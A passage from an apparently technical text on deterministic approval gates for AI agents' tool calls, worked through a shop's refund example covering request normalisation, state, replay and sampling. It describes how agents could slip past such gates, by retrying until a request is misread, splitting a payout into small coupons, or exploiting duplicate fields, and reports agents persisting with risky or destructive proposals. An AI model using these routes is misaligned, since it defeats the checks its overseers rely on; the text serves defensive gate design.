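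When a customer says a machine's water tank is cracked, the shop can check part of the claim against records instead of relying on the model to assess all of it. It can look up whether the courier recorded damage, whether the machine has a known fault, and whether the customer has already returned it. The gate then doesn't need to use the model for any claim that these records settle.

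## Normalisation: which requests count as the same

A deterministic gate returns the same decision for identical requests, but agents seldom write a request in exactly the same way twice. An agent might produce either of these calls for the cracked coffee machine:

```
{"tool": "refund", "order": "DE-20417", "amount": 480,
 "currency": "EUR", "reason": "Water tank cracked"}

{"order": "de-20417", "amount": 480.00,
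 "reason": "Water tank cracked", "tool": "refund"}
```

Staff at the shop would treat these two calls as the same refund. The lower call lists the fields in a different order, writes the order number in lowercase and omits the currency, which defaults to the euro. But a program that compares the calls character by character would treat them as different requests, so the gate could allow one, escalate the other and still be deterministic. To prevent this, a normaliser rewrites both calls into one standard form before the gate decides.

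### Equivalence and standard forms

The shop has to choose which requests count as the same. We write $x \sim y$ when requests $x$ and $y$ count as the same. This has to be an equivalence relation: $x \sim x$ for every request $x$; if $x \sim y$, then $y \sim x$; and if $x \sim y$ and $y \sim z$, then $x \sim z$. It then sorts all requests into separate groups, called equivalence classes.

The condition on three requests rules out some tempting rules for equivalence. Suppose the shop treated two amounts as equivalent whenever they differed by no more than a cent. Then 480.00 would be equivalent to 480.01, which would be equivalent to 480.02, and so on, so the condition would make 480.00 equivalent to 5,000. Treating two written reasons as equivalent when their similarity score passes some threshold causes the same problem.

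Normalisation is a function $N$ that sends every request in a class to one member of that class, its standard or canonical form:

$$N(x) \sim x \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \sim y \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(y)$$

Normalising a second time therefore changes nothing. Since $N(x)$ is equivalent to $x$, both have the same standard form, so $N(N(x)) = N(x)$. Requests from different classes never share a standard form, because if $N(x) = N(y)$, then $x \sim N(x) = N(y) \sim y$.

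These conditions tie $N$ to the chosen relation, but the relation itself may be a bad choice. A shop that treated all refund requests as equivalent could meet the conditions by turning each one into "refund 1 euro". The relation must therefore also keep requests separate if their effects differ, including their effects on the gate. The reason for a refund doesn't change the payment, but the gate's model takes it as input, so the standard form has to keep it.

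A tester can use sample requests to check that the normaliser leaves its own output unchanged, merges pairs of requests that mean the same thing, and keeps apart pairs that would do different things.

Designers disagree about what belongs in the standard form. Fatmi's Faramesh system records the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the context and the "blast radius" (how much the action could affect). *AIRGuard* (2026) reduces each call to a capability from a fixed list, a target, an expected effect, and the resource that most directly caused the agent to propose the action. A refund proposed after the agent reads the shop's own records therefore differs from the same refund proposed after it reads a customer's email. This lets a gate be stricter about actions prompted by outside text, but it also means the same payment can get two different decisions, depending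 on what the agent read beforehand.

### Normalising the refund step by step

Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format made of named fields. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a standard form for JSON, though it is an informational document and not an official internet standard. The method removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names at every level and encodes the result as bytes in a fixed way. It never reorders lists, because their order may matter. If the agent lists two returned items in a different order, the shop has to decide whether that is the same refund.

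The method also writes each number in only one way, so 480.00 and 4.8e2 both become 480. But it assumes that every number fits double precision, a common computer format that holds only about 16 digits. An ordinary JavaScript program reads the order number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so it treats two different orders as the same. Rundgren and colleagues say applications should put such numbers in quotation marks, and they mention money as another case where the number format causes trouble. But their method does not change quoted text, so "480" and "480.00" stay different. The shop has to set its own format for amounts, such as a whole number of cents.

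An amount also needs a currency. The normaliser can safely merge 480 euros with 48,000 euro cents, but it shouldn't convert dollars into euros, because the standard form would then change with the exchange rate. It should reject a request with an ambiguous amount instead of guessing. For example, a German who writes "1.500" usually means fifteen hundred, while an English writer means one and a half.

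As Rundgren and colleagues point out, JSON has no default values, so the shop has to fill in the missing currency itself. It should write every default into the request, including where the money goes. Otherwise, if the payment function's default destination changed from the customer's card to store credit, the same short request would have a different effect but keep the same standard form. An empty value can also differ from a missing one. In many functions that update a customer's record, leaving out the phone number keeps the old one, while sending `null` erases it.

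Text that looks identical can also be encoded differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows "é" to be written as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) calls such sequences canonically equivalent, because they should always look and behave the same. A looser relation, compatibility equivalence, also matches "¼" with "1/4" and a raised digit with an ordinary one. Of the standard's four normalised forms, NFC and NFD merge only canonically equivalent text, while NFKC and NFKD also merge text that is compatibility equivalent.

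The looser forms can change what a text means. If a customer complains that the pump reaches only 10⁵ pascals, NFKC changes the figure to 105, about a thousandth of the pressure. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply these forms blindly, and NFC is the safer choice for the reason field. The shop has to normalise the text itself before it applies *RFC 8785*, which requires programs to leave Unicode text as it is. Order numbers are better limited to plain letters, digits and hyphens, because none of the four forms merges a Latin "A" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

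Joining two normalised texts can produce one that is not normalised, for example when an accent at the start of one attaches to a letter at the end of the other. The shop should therefore assemble the whole reason before normalising it. Later versions of Unicode can also add characters. The Unicode Consortium promises that a text will normalise the same way in any two versions from 4.1 onwards, but only if both versions include all its characters. The latest edition of the rules, *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), covers version 18.0.

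The shop's database determines whether "DE-20417" and "de-20417" are the same order, and what a leading zero means. One example from Rundgren and colleagues contains the value "055". Some programs keep it as text and write "055", while others convert it to a number and write "55". If two copies of the gate handled it differently, the same request would have two standard forms.

File paths are a well-known source of security errors. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before they normalise it. In its example, a program accepts any path that begins with "/safe_dir/". An attacker sends "/safe_dir/../", which passes the check. But two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads to "/", the top of the file system. The corrected program works out the real path before checking it. An agent that attaches photographs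 from a claims folder needs a gate that does the same.

MITRE also warns against decoding an input twice. In web addresses, "%2e" stands for a dot and "%25" for a percent sign. Decoding "%252e" once gives "%2e", and decoding it again gives a dot. Because repeating the step changes the result, decoding can't be part of a normaliser that must leave its own output unchanged. The shop should decode the request exactly once and then normalise it.

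The last step is to compute a hash of the normalised bytes. Identical bytes always give the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can find two different byte strings that share one. The hash is a convenient label for an equivalence class, but it doesn't correct for incomplete normalisation, since a single leftover space produces a completely different value.

The choice of fields also matters. In *Action Reference*, Ives (2026) proposes an identifier for agent actions that anyone can compute from the agent's identity, the type of action, its scope and a timestamp, using *RFC 8785*. This works well for a receipt, which should refer to one event. The identifier wouldn't help the shop recognise a repeated refund request, since the timestamp changes each time.

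### Merging too little and merging too much

A normaliser that merges too few requests can give the same action two decisions, while one that merges too many applies one decision to different actions.

| Two requests | Same action? | What happens if the normaliser gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 480 and of 480.00 euros | Yes | After a refusal, the agent gets a new decision by adding two zeros |
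| Refunds to customer C-118 and customer c-118, who are one person | Yes | The gate keeps two refund counts, and the customer can exceed the monthly limit |
| Refund of 480 euros and of 480 Kuwaiti dinars | No | An approval for the euros also covers the dinars, which are worth more than twice as much |
| Refund for each of two identical machines in one order | No | The shop treats an honest claim as a duplicate |

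Failing to merge equivalent requests often does no harm when written rules decide. Both 480 and 480.00 are less than 500, so the amount rule gives the same result without normalisation. It causes problems when part of the gate depends on the exact spelling. A language model may answer differently, a search of earlier decisions may find no match, and a check against a list of blocked accounts may miss an account written in lowercase.

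Merging too many requests is usually more dangerous than merging too few, because the gate may approve something it has never checked. When the shop isn't sure whether two requests are equivalent, it should normally keep them apart, though the customer with two refund counts shows that this isn't always safe. A strict input format is often better than a clever normaliser. If the refund function accepts only whole cents and order numbers in capitals, and rejects everything else, few requests will need merging.

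Fatmi also uses the hash to stop double payments. Once his system has carried out an action with a given hash, it won't carry out another copy unless the policy allows repeats. In his test, 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of one request, and the system never executed it twice. This would protect the shop from an agent that sends the same refund again by mistake. But a customer may order two identical coffee machines and find both tanks cracked. The two claims have the same order number, amount and reason, so the shop would pay only one of them. Each request needs another field, such as the item's line number in the order, to distinguish the two claims.

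### Executing the normalised request

The gate decides on $N(x)$, so the system must carry out $N(x)$ and discard the original request $x$. Otherwise the payment function may read the original differently from the gate. For example, an agent could send a request with two amount fields, one for 480 euros and one for 4,800. Some JSON parsers keep the first of two fields with the same name, and others keep the last. The gate might approve 480 euros while the payment function pays 4,800. Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate names, but nobody can anticipate every difference between two parsers. The normalised request contains only one amount, so passing it on avoids the problem.

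MITRE lists a similar failure in a real product, which changed the first two letters of a file extension after its security check. Attackers could get past the login by asking for a file ending in ".ats" instead of ".hts".

Executing the normalised request also makes errors in normalisation less dangerous. If the normaliser rounds an order number to that of another order, the shop refunds the wrong order, but the gate has still applied its rules to the order that the shop refunds.

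In Fatmi's system, a tool runs an action only if it comes with a signed approval that contains the hash of the checked request. He reports that all 10,000 attempts to use an old approval for a new action failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly. These results fit poorly with the 99.93% coverage he reports for normal operation. He defines coverage as the share of execution attempts that did not end in an execution without a valid approval. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 led to an unapproved action. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced, but such a system ought to stop malformed requests.

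The signed hash is not enough if the tool checks the hash of the normalised request but then runs the original. Any request with the same hash could then use the approval, including one that the normaliser should have treated as different.

### How Faramesh normalises a request

Fatmi gives normalisation a larger role than most gate designers do. His system extracts the parts of a proposal that affect execution and discards the rest, including any justification in ordinary language. It then fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary, puts the fields in a fixed order and computes the hash. The policy never receives the agent's original wording.

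Discarding justifications would be a problem for the shop. The claim that the tank is cracked is a justification in ordinary language, and the gate's model has nothing to assess without it. The shop would have to declare the reason as a parameter of the refund so that the system kept it.

Fatmi sets four requirements for normalisation: every action has exactly one standard form, equivalent proposals share that form, the process is deterministic, and every decision and execution stays tied to the form by its hash. A normaliser that turned every request into "refund 1 euro" could meet all four, because none of them requires different actions to have different forms. Fatmi adds this in a remark on one of his examples, where he writes that any change in meaning produces a new form.

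A gate that decides on raw proposals can be deterministic, because it can return the same decision every time it receives the same raw text. He also argues that such a gate cannot be deterministic, because equivalent proposals can have many spellings. That reason supports only the weaker claim that, without normalisation, a gate may treat equivalent proposals differently.

Fatmi's worked example has three versions of a short email with the subject "hi" and the text "ok". The first is plain, the second lists the same fields in a different order, and the third has a space after "ok" and an extra field set to null. All three normalise to the same bytes, so they have the same hash. *RFC 8785* would merge only the first two, because it keeps the space and the extra field. Merging the third version therefore depends on further rules about meaning, which Fatmi had to choose.

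A rule that trims trailing spaces is safe only for particular fields, so somebody who knows what each field does has to write it. A space after the last word of an email makes no difference, but a user whose password lost its final space could no longer log in. In Markdown, a common format for documentation, two spaces at the end of a line create a line break. A file name that ends in a space can refer to a different file from one that doesn't. Likewise, the email function presumably ignores the extra null field, but another function might not.

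Fatmi got the same hash in all 10,000 repetitions, which is good evidence of repeatability on his machine. This is not surprising, since sorting fields and trimming spaces are ordinary software operations. He used a test program built for his own system, and a test on one computer can't find differences between servers, such as one that writes "055" where another writes "55".

The bigger limitation is that a single hash is evidence only that the normaliser merges requests, not that it keeps different ones apart. A normaliser that turned everything into "refund 1 euro" would also produce one hash in 10,000 runs. To rule this out, a tester has to check that requests with different effects get different hashes. Fatmi's tests with old approvals provide some evidence of this, because a hash mismatch was one of the grounds for rejecting them. But it is easy to separate actions that have little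 in common, and harder to separate those that differ only by a space, a null or a near-synonym.

Fatmi created the test requests himself by reordering fields, swapping terms such as "prod" and "production", changing the format, and adding or leaving out defaults. His rules are designed to handle these kinds of variation, so the results don't show how the system would perform on variants from real agents. He also ran randomly varied agent outputs through the gate, and the decisions always agreed. All the outputs compared in that experiment had the same standard form by design, so it tested the decision step and not the normaliser.

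### Requests in free text

In one much harder example, Fatmi gives the same standard form to the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two JSON calls, one that uses the word "deploy" and one that uses "release". A list of synonyms is enough to merge the two calls if the words mean the same thing. In many software teams they don't, because the team deploys new code to its servers first and releases it to users later.

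The sentence needs a program that can interpret English, but Fatmi excludes semantic interpretation from the system's scope in his abstract. He also reports a median normalisation time of 0.42 milliseconds, which is far too fast for a call to a large language model. His measurements therefore probably cover only structured requests, with the English sentence illustrating an aim.

Suppose the shop does use a language model for this step. An order consists of the coffee machine for 480 euros and a set of filters for 40 euros. The customer writes, "Please refund the machine, I'm keeping the filters for now." A model $M$ turns the message $x$ into a structured call $y$, the normaliser turns that into the standard form $a$, and the gate decides:

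$$x \xrightarrow{\;M\;} y \xrightarrow{\;N\;} a \xrightarrow{\;G\;} d$$

For simplicity, let $G$ consist only of the two written rules. On one run, the model reads the message as a request for 480 euros, and the gate allows it. On another, it takes "for now" to mean that the filters will come back too, so it asks for 520 euros, which the gate denies. Both decisions are correct for the request that reached the gate. The path from message to decision is therefore nondeterministic, even though the normaliser and the gate are deterministic.

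This variation may not show up in a log. If the shop stores only $a$ and the decision, an auditor who recomputes the decisions will find that they all match. The variation becomes visible only if the shop also stores the customer's message and the model's reading of it, then reruns the model on that message.

*Before the Tool Call* bans model inference from the evaluation path, but its authorisation function starts with a finished tool call. If a model writes that call from a sentence, it does so before the evaluation path begins. A product could therefore comply fully with this ban and still decide differently on the same sentence, because the model may write a different call each time. Anyone who claims that a gate is deterministic has to state where the evaluation path begins.

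Retries also become a problem again if the model's reading of a sentence can vary, because an agent can submit the same sentence until the model misreads a forbidden request as a permitted one. If the system then executes the model's structured call, the agent gets only the permitted action, but if it executes the original sentence, perhaps by handing it to another model, the agent may get the forbidden one. Storing the model's first reading, like storing the first decision, stops only retries that repeat the sentence exactly.

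The agent is itself a language model that turns messages into tool calls, and nobody expects it to be deterministic. This suggests a simpler design than normalising requests with a model, in which the agent does all the interpreting and the gate accepts only structured calls. If the agent misinterprets the customer's message, it proposes the wrong refund, and the gate checks that refund like any other. The gate's guarantee therefore holds even though the agent's interpretation varies.

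A structured call can still contain free text, such as the reason for the refund. The shop could have a model sort reasons into categories like "arrived damaged", "wrong item" and "changed my mind". "The tank was cracked" and "the water container had a crack in it" would then have the same standard form, and written rules could decide the refund based on the category. But the model might choose different categories for the same reason on different runs. It might also put both "the tank was cracked when I opened the box" and "the tank cracked when I dropped it" under "arrived damaged", although only the first customer should get a refund. Customers could pick the category themselves on a form, which avoids the model, but some will pick whichever category gets them a refund.

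Fatmi acknowledges that normalisation removes differences in wording but can't recover a meaning that the request never specified. If a customer has bought two coffee machines and asks for a refund on "the machine", the shop should ask which one. "Refund my latest order" is clear enough, but to normalise it the shop has to look up the order number, and the answer changes as soon as the customer buys something else.

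## System state: what must be held fixed besides the request

A customer's latest order number is one of many facts that can change a decision while the request stays the same. In the definition of determinism, these facts belong to the policy $P$ or the state $S$. Before the shop can test its gate or rerun an old decision, it has to list these facts and work out how much control it has over each. It can record a fact by saving its value with the decision, or freeze a fact by holding it at a chosen value while the gate runs again. It can only observe other facts, usually because they depend on someone else's computers.

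### An inventory for the refund gate

| Part of the state | How it could change the decision on the 480 euros | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Someone lowers the limit to 450 euros | Record and freeze |
| Counters and earlier actions | The customer receives another refund | Record; freeze in a test copy of the database |
| Approvals | A manager withdraws an approval for this claim | Record; freeze in a test copy |
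| Clock | A new month begins and the refund count returns to zero | Record; freeze if the gate receives the time as an input |
| Retrieved data | The courier adds a note about damage | Record the answer; freeze it by reusing the recorded answer |
| Conversation history | The customer mentions having dropped the machine | Record and freeze |
| Prompt and model settings | Someone rewrites the question to the judge | Record and freeze |
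| Model version | The provider updates the model | Freeze on the shop's own computers; otherwise record the version the provider reports |
| Serving software | The server processes the prompt together with different prompts | Freeze in part on the shop's own computers; otherwise only observe |

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) similarly classify variation in AI agents by the layer where it enters. They point out that a fixed random seed cannot keep a webpage or database row unchanged, or make a hosted service run under the same hidden conditions.

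They also distinguish an agent's state from the model's context, the text that the software assembles from that state and sends to the model. Suppose the refund gate looks up the courier's notes and adds them to the judge's prompt. If the courier adds a note between two submissions of the same refund, the prompts will differ, though a tester may think they were identical. The shop should therefore store the assembled prompt as well as the refund request. *Replayable Financial Agents* also recommends recording both the settings the developers requested and those the software actually sent to the provider.

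Even the policy version can be hard to determine, because servers often keep a temporary copy of the policy and so receive new versions late. NVIDIA's *Policy Engine*, the documentation for one such system, gives a delay of up to about ten seconds by default. If the shop lowers its limit at noon, two copies of the gate may briefly apply different limits. The record must include the version the gate used, which may not be the latest one the shop published.

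### Declaring too little and declaring too much

If the shop forgets the refund count and declares only the policy version and the date, its log may contain two identical requests for a 480-euro refund on the same day under the same policy, one allowed and one denied. The gate then appears nondeterministic, although it applied its rule correctly both times. Adding the count to $S$ resolves the apparent contradiction.

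The opposite mistake is to include a unique request number in the state. No two runs then have the same state, so the definition doesn't constrain their decisions. Even a gate that tossed a coin for every refund would satisfy it vacuously. A timestamp in nanoseconds has nearly the same effect. So does a hash of the entire database if the gate writes its log there, because every decision adds an entry.

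The shop can safely leave the request number out of the declared input if the gate only copies it into its log, because the number then can't affect the decision. The shop should also leave it out if the gate uses it, for example to choose which of two models judges the claim. Tests may then produce two decisions for the same declared input, which is the right result, since a request number should not change a customer's answer.

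The shop should declare other facts only as precisely as its gate uses them. The refund limit depends on the month, so two requests on 6 and 7 October with the same count are in the same state under the two rules. If the judge's prompt contains the exact time, their states differ.

A reproducibility claim can be meaningful even when the state it depends on is very large. *Insuring Every Action* includes all database tables, the audit log, the remaining budget and any unused permissions in the state. Because the log keeps growing, this state practically never recurs in live use. But the paper makes its claim about whole sequences. If the gate receives the same series of proposals from the same starting state under the same contract, every decision and log entry should be byte-for-byte identical. Testers can check this because they can restore the starting state.

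The promise does little about retries, though, because a refused request adds an entry to the log, which changes the state hash that the gate uses to set its random seed. When the agent repeats the request, the gate draws new samples.

Like a request, a state must be normalised before it is hashed. Two databases may hold the same facts in a different order, for example. *Insuring Every Action* sorts tables and columns by name and rows by their key, rounds decimal values to six places, and writes timestamps in UTC to the millisecond.

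### Gates with memory

The refund gate has memory, because each payment it allows changes the count it will read next time. If $S_t$ is the state before request number $t$, one step of the gate and the payment system together is

$$(d_t, S_{t+1}) = F(a_t, P, S_t)$$

If $F$ is deterministic, two runs that start from the same state and receive the same sequence of requests will produce the same decisions. That sequence must also include any outside change to the state, such as an employee correcting the count.

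Suppose a tester submits the coffee-machine refund four times and the judge returns "plausible" whenever the gate calls it. The count starts at two, so the decisions are allow, deny, deny and deny. The decisions differ because the first refund changed the count, so the tester has checked one request in two different states. To test the same state each time, the tester has to save a copy of it, called a snapshot, and restore that copy before each run. The count is then two every time, and the gate should return allow four times.

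The snapshot has to cover everything the gate writes. If the gate stores its first decision on each request, as described earlier, the tester has to restore those records before each run as well. Otherwise the first run queries the model and the other three return the stored decision, so the test would show perfect agreement even if the model's answers vary.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a real payment or a sent email, so the test needs a stand-in for the payment function that raises the count but moves no money. *Replayable Financial Agents* likewise recommends resetting the simulated environment between attempts whenever an agent's tools can change it.

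A test of repeatability should reset the gate's state, but a live gate needs its memory of earlier actions. *Insuring Every Action* describes a gate that assigns each risky action a price, called a reserve, and subtracts it from a fixed budget. If the reserve exceeds the remaining budget, the gate escalates the action or replaces it with a safer one, such as a draft for a human to approve. In one test, the gate blocked an agent's attempt to pay out 500 dollars as a single refund, because the refund required a reserve of 675 against a budget of 500. But the gate required no reserve for small payments, so an agent that split the sum into ten 50-dollar coupons was able to pay out all of it.

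The fix was to remember what each customer had already received. For a running total of $E$ dollars above 50, the reserve became

$$1.5 \times (E - 50)$$

which is 675 for the full 500 dollars, whether or not the agent splits it. A running total alone would still let some coupons through. Seven of them need a reserve of 450, which fits the budget, while an eighth would raise it to 525. The gate therefore also adds up the whole bundle before paying any part of it. That works if the coupons arrive together. If the agent proposed them one at a time, the gate could not know at the first coupon that nine more would follow.

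### Between the check and the payment

The state can also change after the gate has decided. Suppose the gate allows the 480 euros at 10:00, when the count is two, but the payment system is busy and doesn't pay until 10:05. At 10:02 the same customer receives another refund, which raises the count to three. The 10:05 payment then breaks the monthly limit even though the gate's decision was correct. If a human has to approve the refund, the delay may last days.

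Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents cause it when they check something in one tool call and act on it in a later one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this problem in agents and proposed, among other remedies, merging the check and the action into a single call. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that a combination of remedies reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

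A gate can go further than that, because no payment should happen without its approval. *Insuring Every Action* uses three steps:

1. The gate normalises the proposal, reads the data it needs and calculates the reserve. Nothing changes yet.
2. If the reserve fits the budget, the gate subtracts it and issues a signed token. The token contains hashes of the action and of the data that the gate read, along with the policy version, the position in the budget ledger and an expiry time.
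3. Before acting, the software that carries out the action compares the token with the current values. If anything differs, the token is void, and the gate must decide again or fall back on the safe alternative.

For the refund, the token would contain a hash of a record with a count of two. By 10:05 the record has changed, so the hashes don't match. The gate evaluates the request again and denies it.

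The hash should cover only the data that the gate read. If it covered the shop's whole database, any other customer's purchase would void the token, and in a busy shop few refunds would go through. The comparison and the payment must happen as one indivisible step, or the count could change between them. This is hard to arrange when an outside bank makes the payment, but the shop can instead add the refund to the count as soon as the gate approves it and subtract it if the payment fails. *Insuring Every Action* handles its budget in much the same way, so two agents acting at the same moment can't both spend the last of it.

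### What a decision record must contain

To recompute the decision on the coffee machine a month later, an auditor needs the values that the gate used. A record might look like this:

```
{"request":  {"tool": "refund", "order": "DE-20417",
              "amount_cents": 48000, "currency": "EUR",
              "reason": "Water tank cracked"},
 "policy":   "refunds-v12",
 "gate":     "3.4.1",
 "state":    {"refunds_this_month": 2,
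              "time": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z"},
 "judge":    {"model": "judge-2026-08", "prompt": "...",
              "answer": "plausible"},
 "decision": "allow"}
```

The auditor loads version 12 of the policy and version 3.4.1 of the gate's software, then sets the count and the time to the recorded values. Both rules pass, the replay software supplies the stored answer "plausible" instead of calling the model, and the gate returns "allow", which matches the record. This only works if the shop has kept version 12, because the record contains the policy's name but not its text.

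Fatmi calls a record complete if someone can recompute the decision and detect tampering from the record alone, without access to the agent or any live system. The example is incomplete by that standard because it has neither the policy text nor a signature.

Some writing on agents uses "replay" more loosely. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing a recorded run from re-executing it, in which a live model receives the old inputs and may answer differently. The system has four replay modes, and the paper claims determinism only for the one that substitutes stored model answers.

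A successful replay shows that the decision follows from the recorded facts, but not that those facts were true. If a database fault had set the count to two when the customer had received five refunds, the replay would still return allow. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly notes that replay establishes internal consistency under the recorded context, but not that the outside world still resembles that context. The paper divides a run's dependencies into calculations that software can repeat, data that it can capture in a snapshot, and varying inputs that nobody captured. A step that depends on such inputs cannot be replayed.

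### Time as an input

The clock is easy to overlook because a program can read it without any sign of this in the request. Open Policy Agent's *time-now-ns-twice*, a page of guidance for rule writers, names two functions that can change a decision while the input stays the same. `http.send` fetches data from another server, and `time.now_ns` reads the clock. For example, a rule that rejects expired login tokens will accept a request before the token expires and refuse an identical one afterward.

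Open Policy Agent returns the same current time throughout an evaluation, however often a rule reads it. Older systems didn't necessarily do so. In 2003, *another small time/date issue*, a message to a mailing list of the standards body OASIS, pointed out that the specification under discussion had no rule about whether the current time must stay constant during an evaluation. Two compliant engines could therefore behave differently.

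Cedar, the language of Amazon's AgentCore Policy, avoids the problem by having no clock. The application passes the time to the gate in the request's context. Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024) considered a `currentTime()` function but left it out because its result would not depend only on its inputs, so the tools that analyse Cedar policies mathematically could not model it. Even the comparison `currentTime() == currentTime()` might be false. Testers would also need some way to override the clock, whereas they can change the date directly when the time is an input.

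*時間型政策支援*, the Chinese edition of AWS's page on time-based policies, gives an example with a refund tool. The gate receives the current time as `context.system.now`, and the rule permits refunds from the start of January 2025 until just before 23:59:59 on the 31st. Taken literally, the rule refuses refunds in the last second of the month. An auditor could explain such a refusal if the application had stored the time it passed to the gate.

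The time zone has to be fixed too. Cedar converts all times to UTC, so half past midnight on 1 November in Berlin becomes 23:30 on 31 October. A customer who had three refunds in October would get another using the Berlin date but be refused using the UTC date. The shop can work out the local month and pass it to the gate, but the Cedar proposal warns that precomputing facts this way makes a policy harder to audit, because part of the logic is then outside the policy.

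*Insuring Every Action* forbids its gate from reading the system clock. The gate numbers its steps instead, and any rule about dates uses an explicit timestamp whose time zone and precision the contract fixes in advance.

### Recording and playing back outside calls

Recording calls to other systems takes more storage than recording the time. Suppose a rule uses `http.send` to ask the courier whether the parcel was damaged. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a log format in which each entry contains the request, the decision, the time and the policy revision. Another field, `nd_builtin_cache`, can hold the name, arguments and result of every call to a non-deterministic function. An auditor can then use the courier's original answer, even if the courier has since changed its records.

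These logs can have gaps, however. If an entry is too large to upload, the software drops the recorded function results and tries again. If the operator has set a rate limit, the software also discards entries above it. Operators can write rules that skip certain decisions or erase sensitive fields, though the names of erased fields are still listed. A shop that wants to replay every refund has to check all these settings, because an entry that shows the decision may still lack the courier's answer.

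Other tools record the traffic of a whole agent. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which places a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) between the agent and everything it contacts. While recording, the proxy saves each request and its response. During replay, it blocks the network, uses a key to match each new request to a saved one, and returns the saved response. In 250 replays across five workloads, Mudasiru measured a fidelity of 1.0, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

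These results are good evidence that the matching worked on those workloads. They don't show that a model would give the same answer twice, because no model ran during the replays. Taiwrash's readme for *agrepl* describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". That is accurate for the network calls, but the readme also explains that the tool reruns the agent's original command, so the agent's own code executes again. If that code reads the computer's clock or a local file, the read doesn't pass through the proxy, and the replay may take a different path.

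The simplest way to replay saved responses is to return them in their original order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) shows that this fails when an agent looks up the same two records in a different order, because each lookup then gets the other's answer. Matching each request to its saved response by content avoids this mix-up. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) identifies each saved model response by a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools.

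Matching a call by its content alone isn't always enough either. Suppose a program asks for a customer's refund count before and after a refund payment. The two requests are identical, but the right answers are two and three. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore checks both a call's content and its position in the sequence before returning a recorded result. Its guarantee covers only the recorded part of a run. It also requires that the program be deterministic given the recorded values, and that testers reset, isolate or restore any outside state that matters.

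Some requests will match nothing in the record. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that the replay then needs an explicit rule. For an audit, the safest rule is to stop and report that the decision cannot be replayed. If the software quietly queried the live model instead, the auditor might mistake a new answer for the old one.

A replay can also reveal undeclared state. *The Log is the Agent* describes permissive and strict replay modes. Code that reads the clock passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one, which identifies the event where the problem arose. In the shop's case, such a failure would show that the record lacks the time.

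### Running old requests under a new policy

The shop can also use these records to test a policy before adopting it. Suppose it considers lowering its limit from 500 to 450 euros. It loads the new rules, leaves the recorded requests and states as they were, and compares the decisions. The refund of 480 euros changes from allow to deny. The shop doesn't have to run the agent again or contact any customer. The *Preview API* from Styra, a vendor of tools for Open Policy Agent, supports this kind of test by letting users submit new rules together with recorded function results.

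Replaying past decisions with the limit raised to 600 euros is harder. Under the old policy, the gate denied a refund of 520 euros without querying the model. Under the new one, both rules may pass, so the decision depends on the model's answer, which the record doesn't contain. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) accepts a replay under a changed policy only if the recorded outputs cover everything the new decision depends on, so the shop can replay the stricter limit in full but not the looser one. It could query the model about the missing cases now, but it should report those answers separately.

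*Insuring Every Action* applied this method on a larger scale. Three language models each worked on four database maintenance scenarios 30 times, for 360 runs in total. No gate restricted the models during these runs. The study then passed the recorded proposals through its gate with different budgets.

| Budget | Average loss per run | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
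| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Every row uses the same proposals, so if the gate is deterministic, the differences between rows come from the budget alone. But the study had tested only individual parts of the gate, such as the state hashing, and had not yet run a test that replays everything and compares the complete logs bit by bit.

Replayed proposals also can't change in response to a refusal, as a live agent's proposals do. In a separate experiment with the same three models and a low budget, the agents made between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky proposals on average after the first refusal, depending on the model and the task. The gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs. The ranking of the models by persistence reversed between the two tasks, so no one could have predicted from the recordings how persistent each model would be.

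The shop would face this problem if it replayed a whole month under the lower limit. If the new policy denies the 480-euro request, the customer's count stays at two, so a later request that the old policy refused might now pass. The replay therefore has to recalculate the count after each decision instead of reading it from the record. It still can't show whether the agent would have asked for 440 euros after the refusal.

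## Why a language model can give different decisions on the same input

A replay can reuse the judge's stored answers, but for a new claim the shop has to query the model, and it can't tell from one answer whether a second query would give the same answer. The answer may change even if the prompt, policy and model stay the same, either because the software picks among possible answers at random or because the model's arithmetic varies slightly between runs.

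### From scores to a decision

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next, it calculates a score, and the software converts these scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In ordinary use, the software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling. The developer sets the temperature $T$. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

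Suppose the refund judge must answer with one token, either "plausible" or "implausible", and "plausible" scores 2.2 points higher for the cracked water tank.

| Temperature | Probability of "plausible" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.998% |
| 0 | 100% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. At temperature 1, the judge outputs "implausible" about one time in ten when given the same claim repeatedly, even if its token scores never change.

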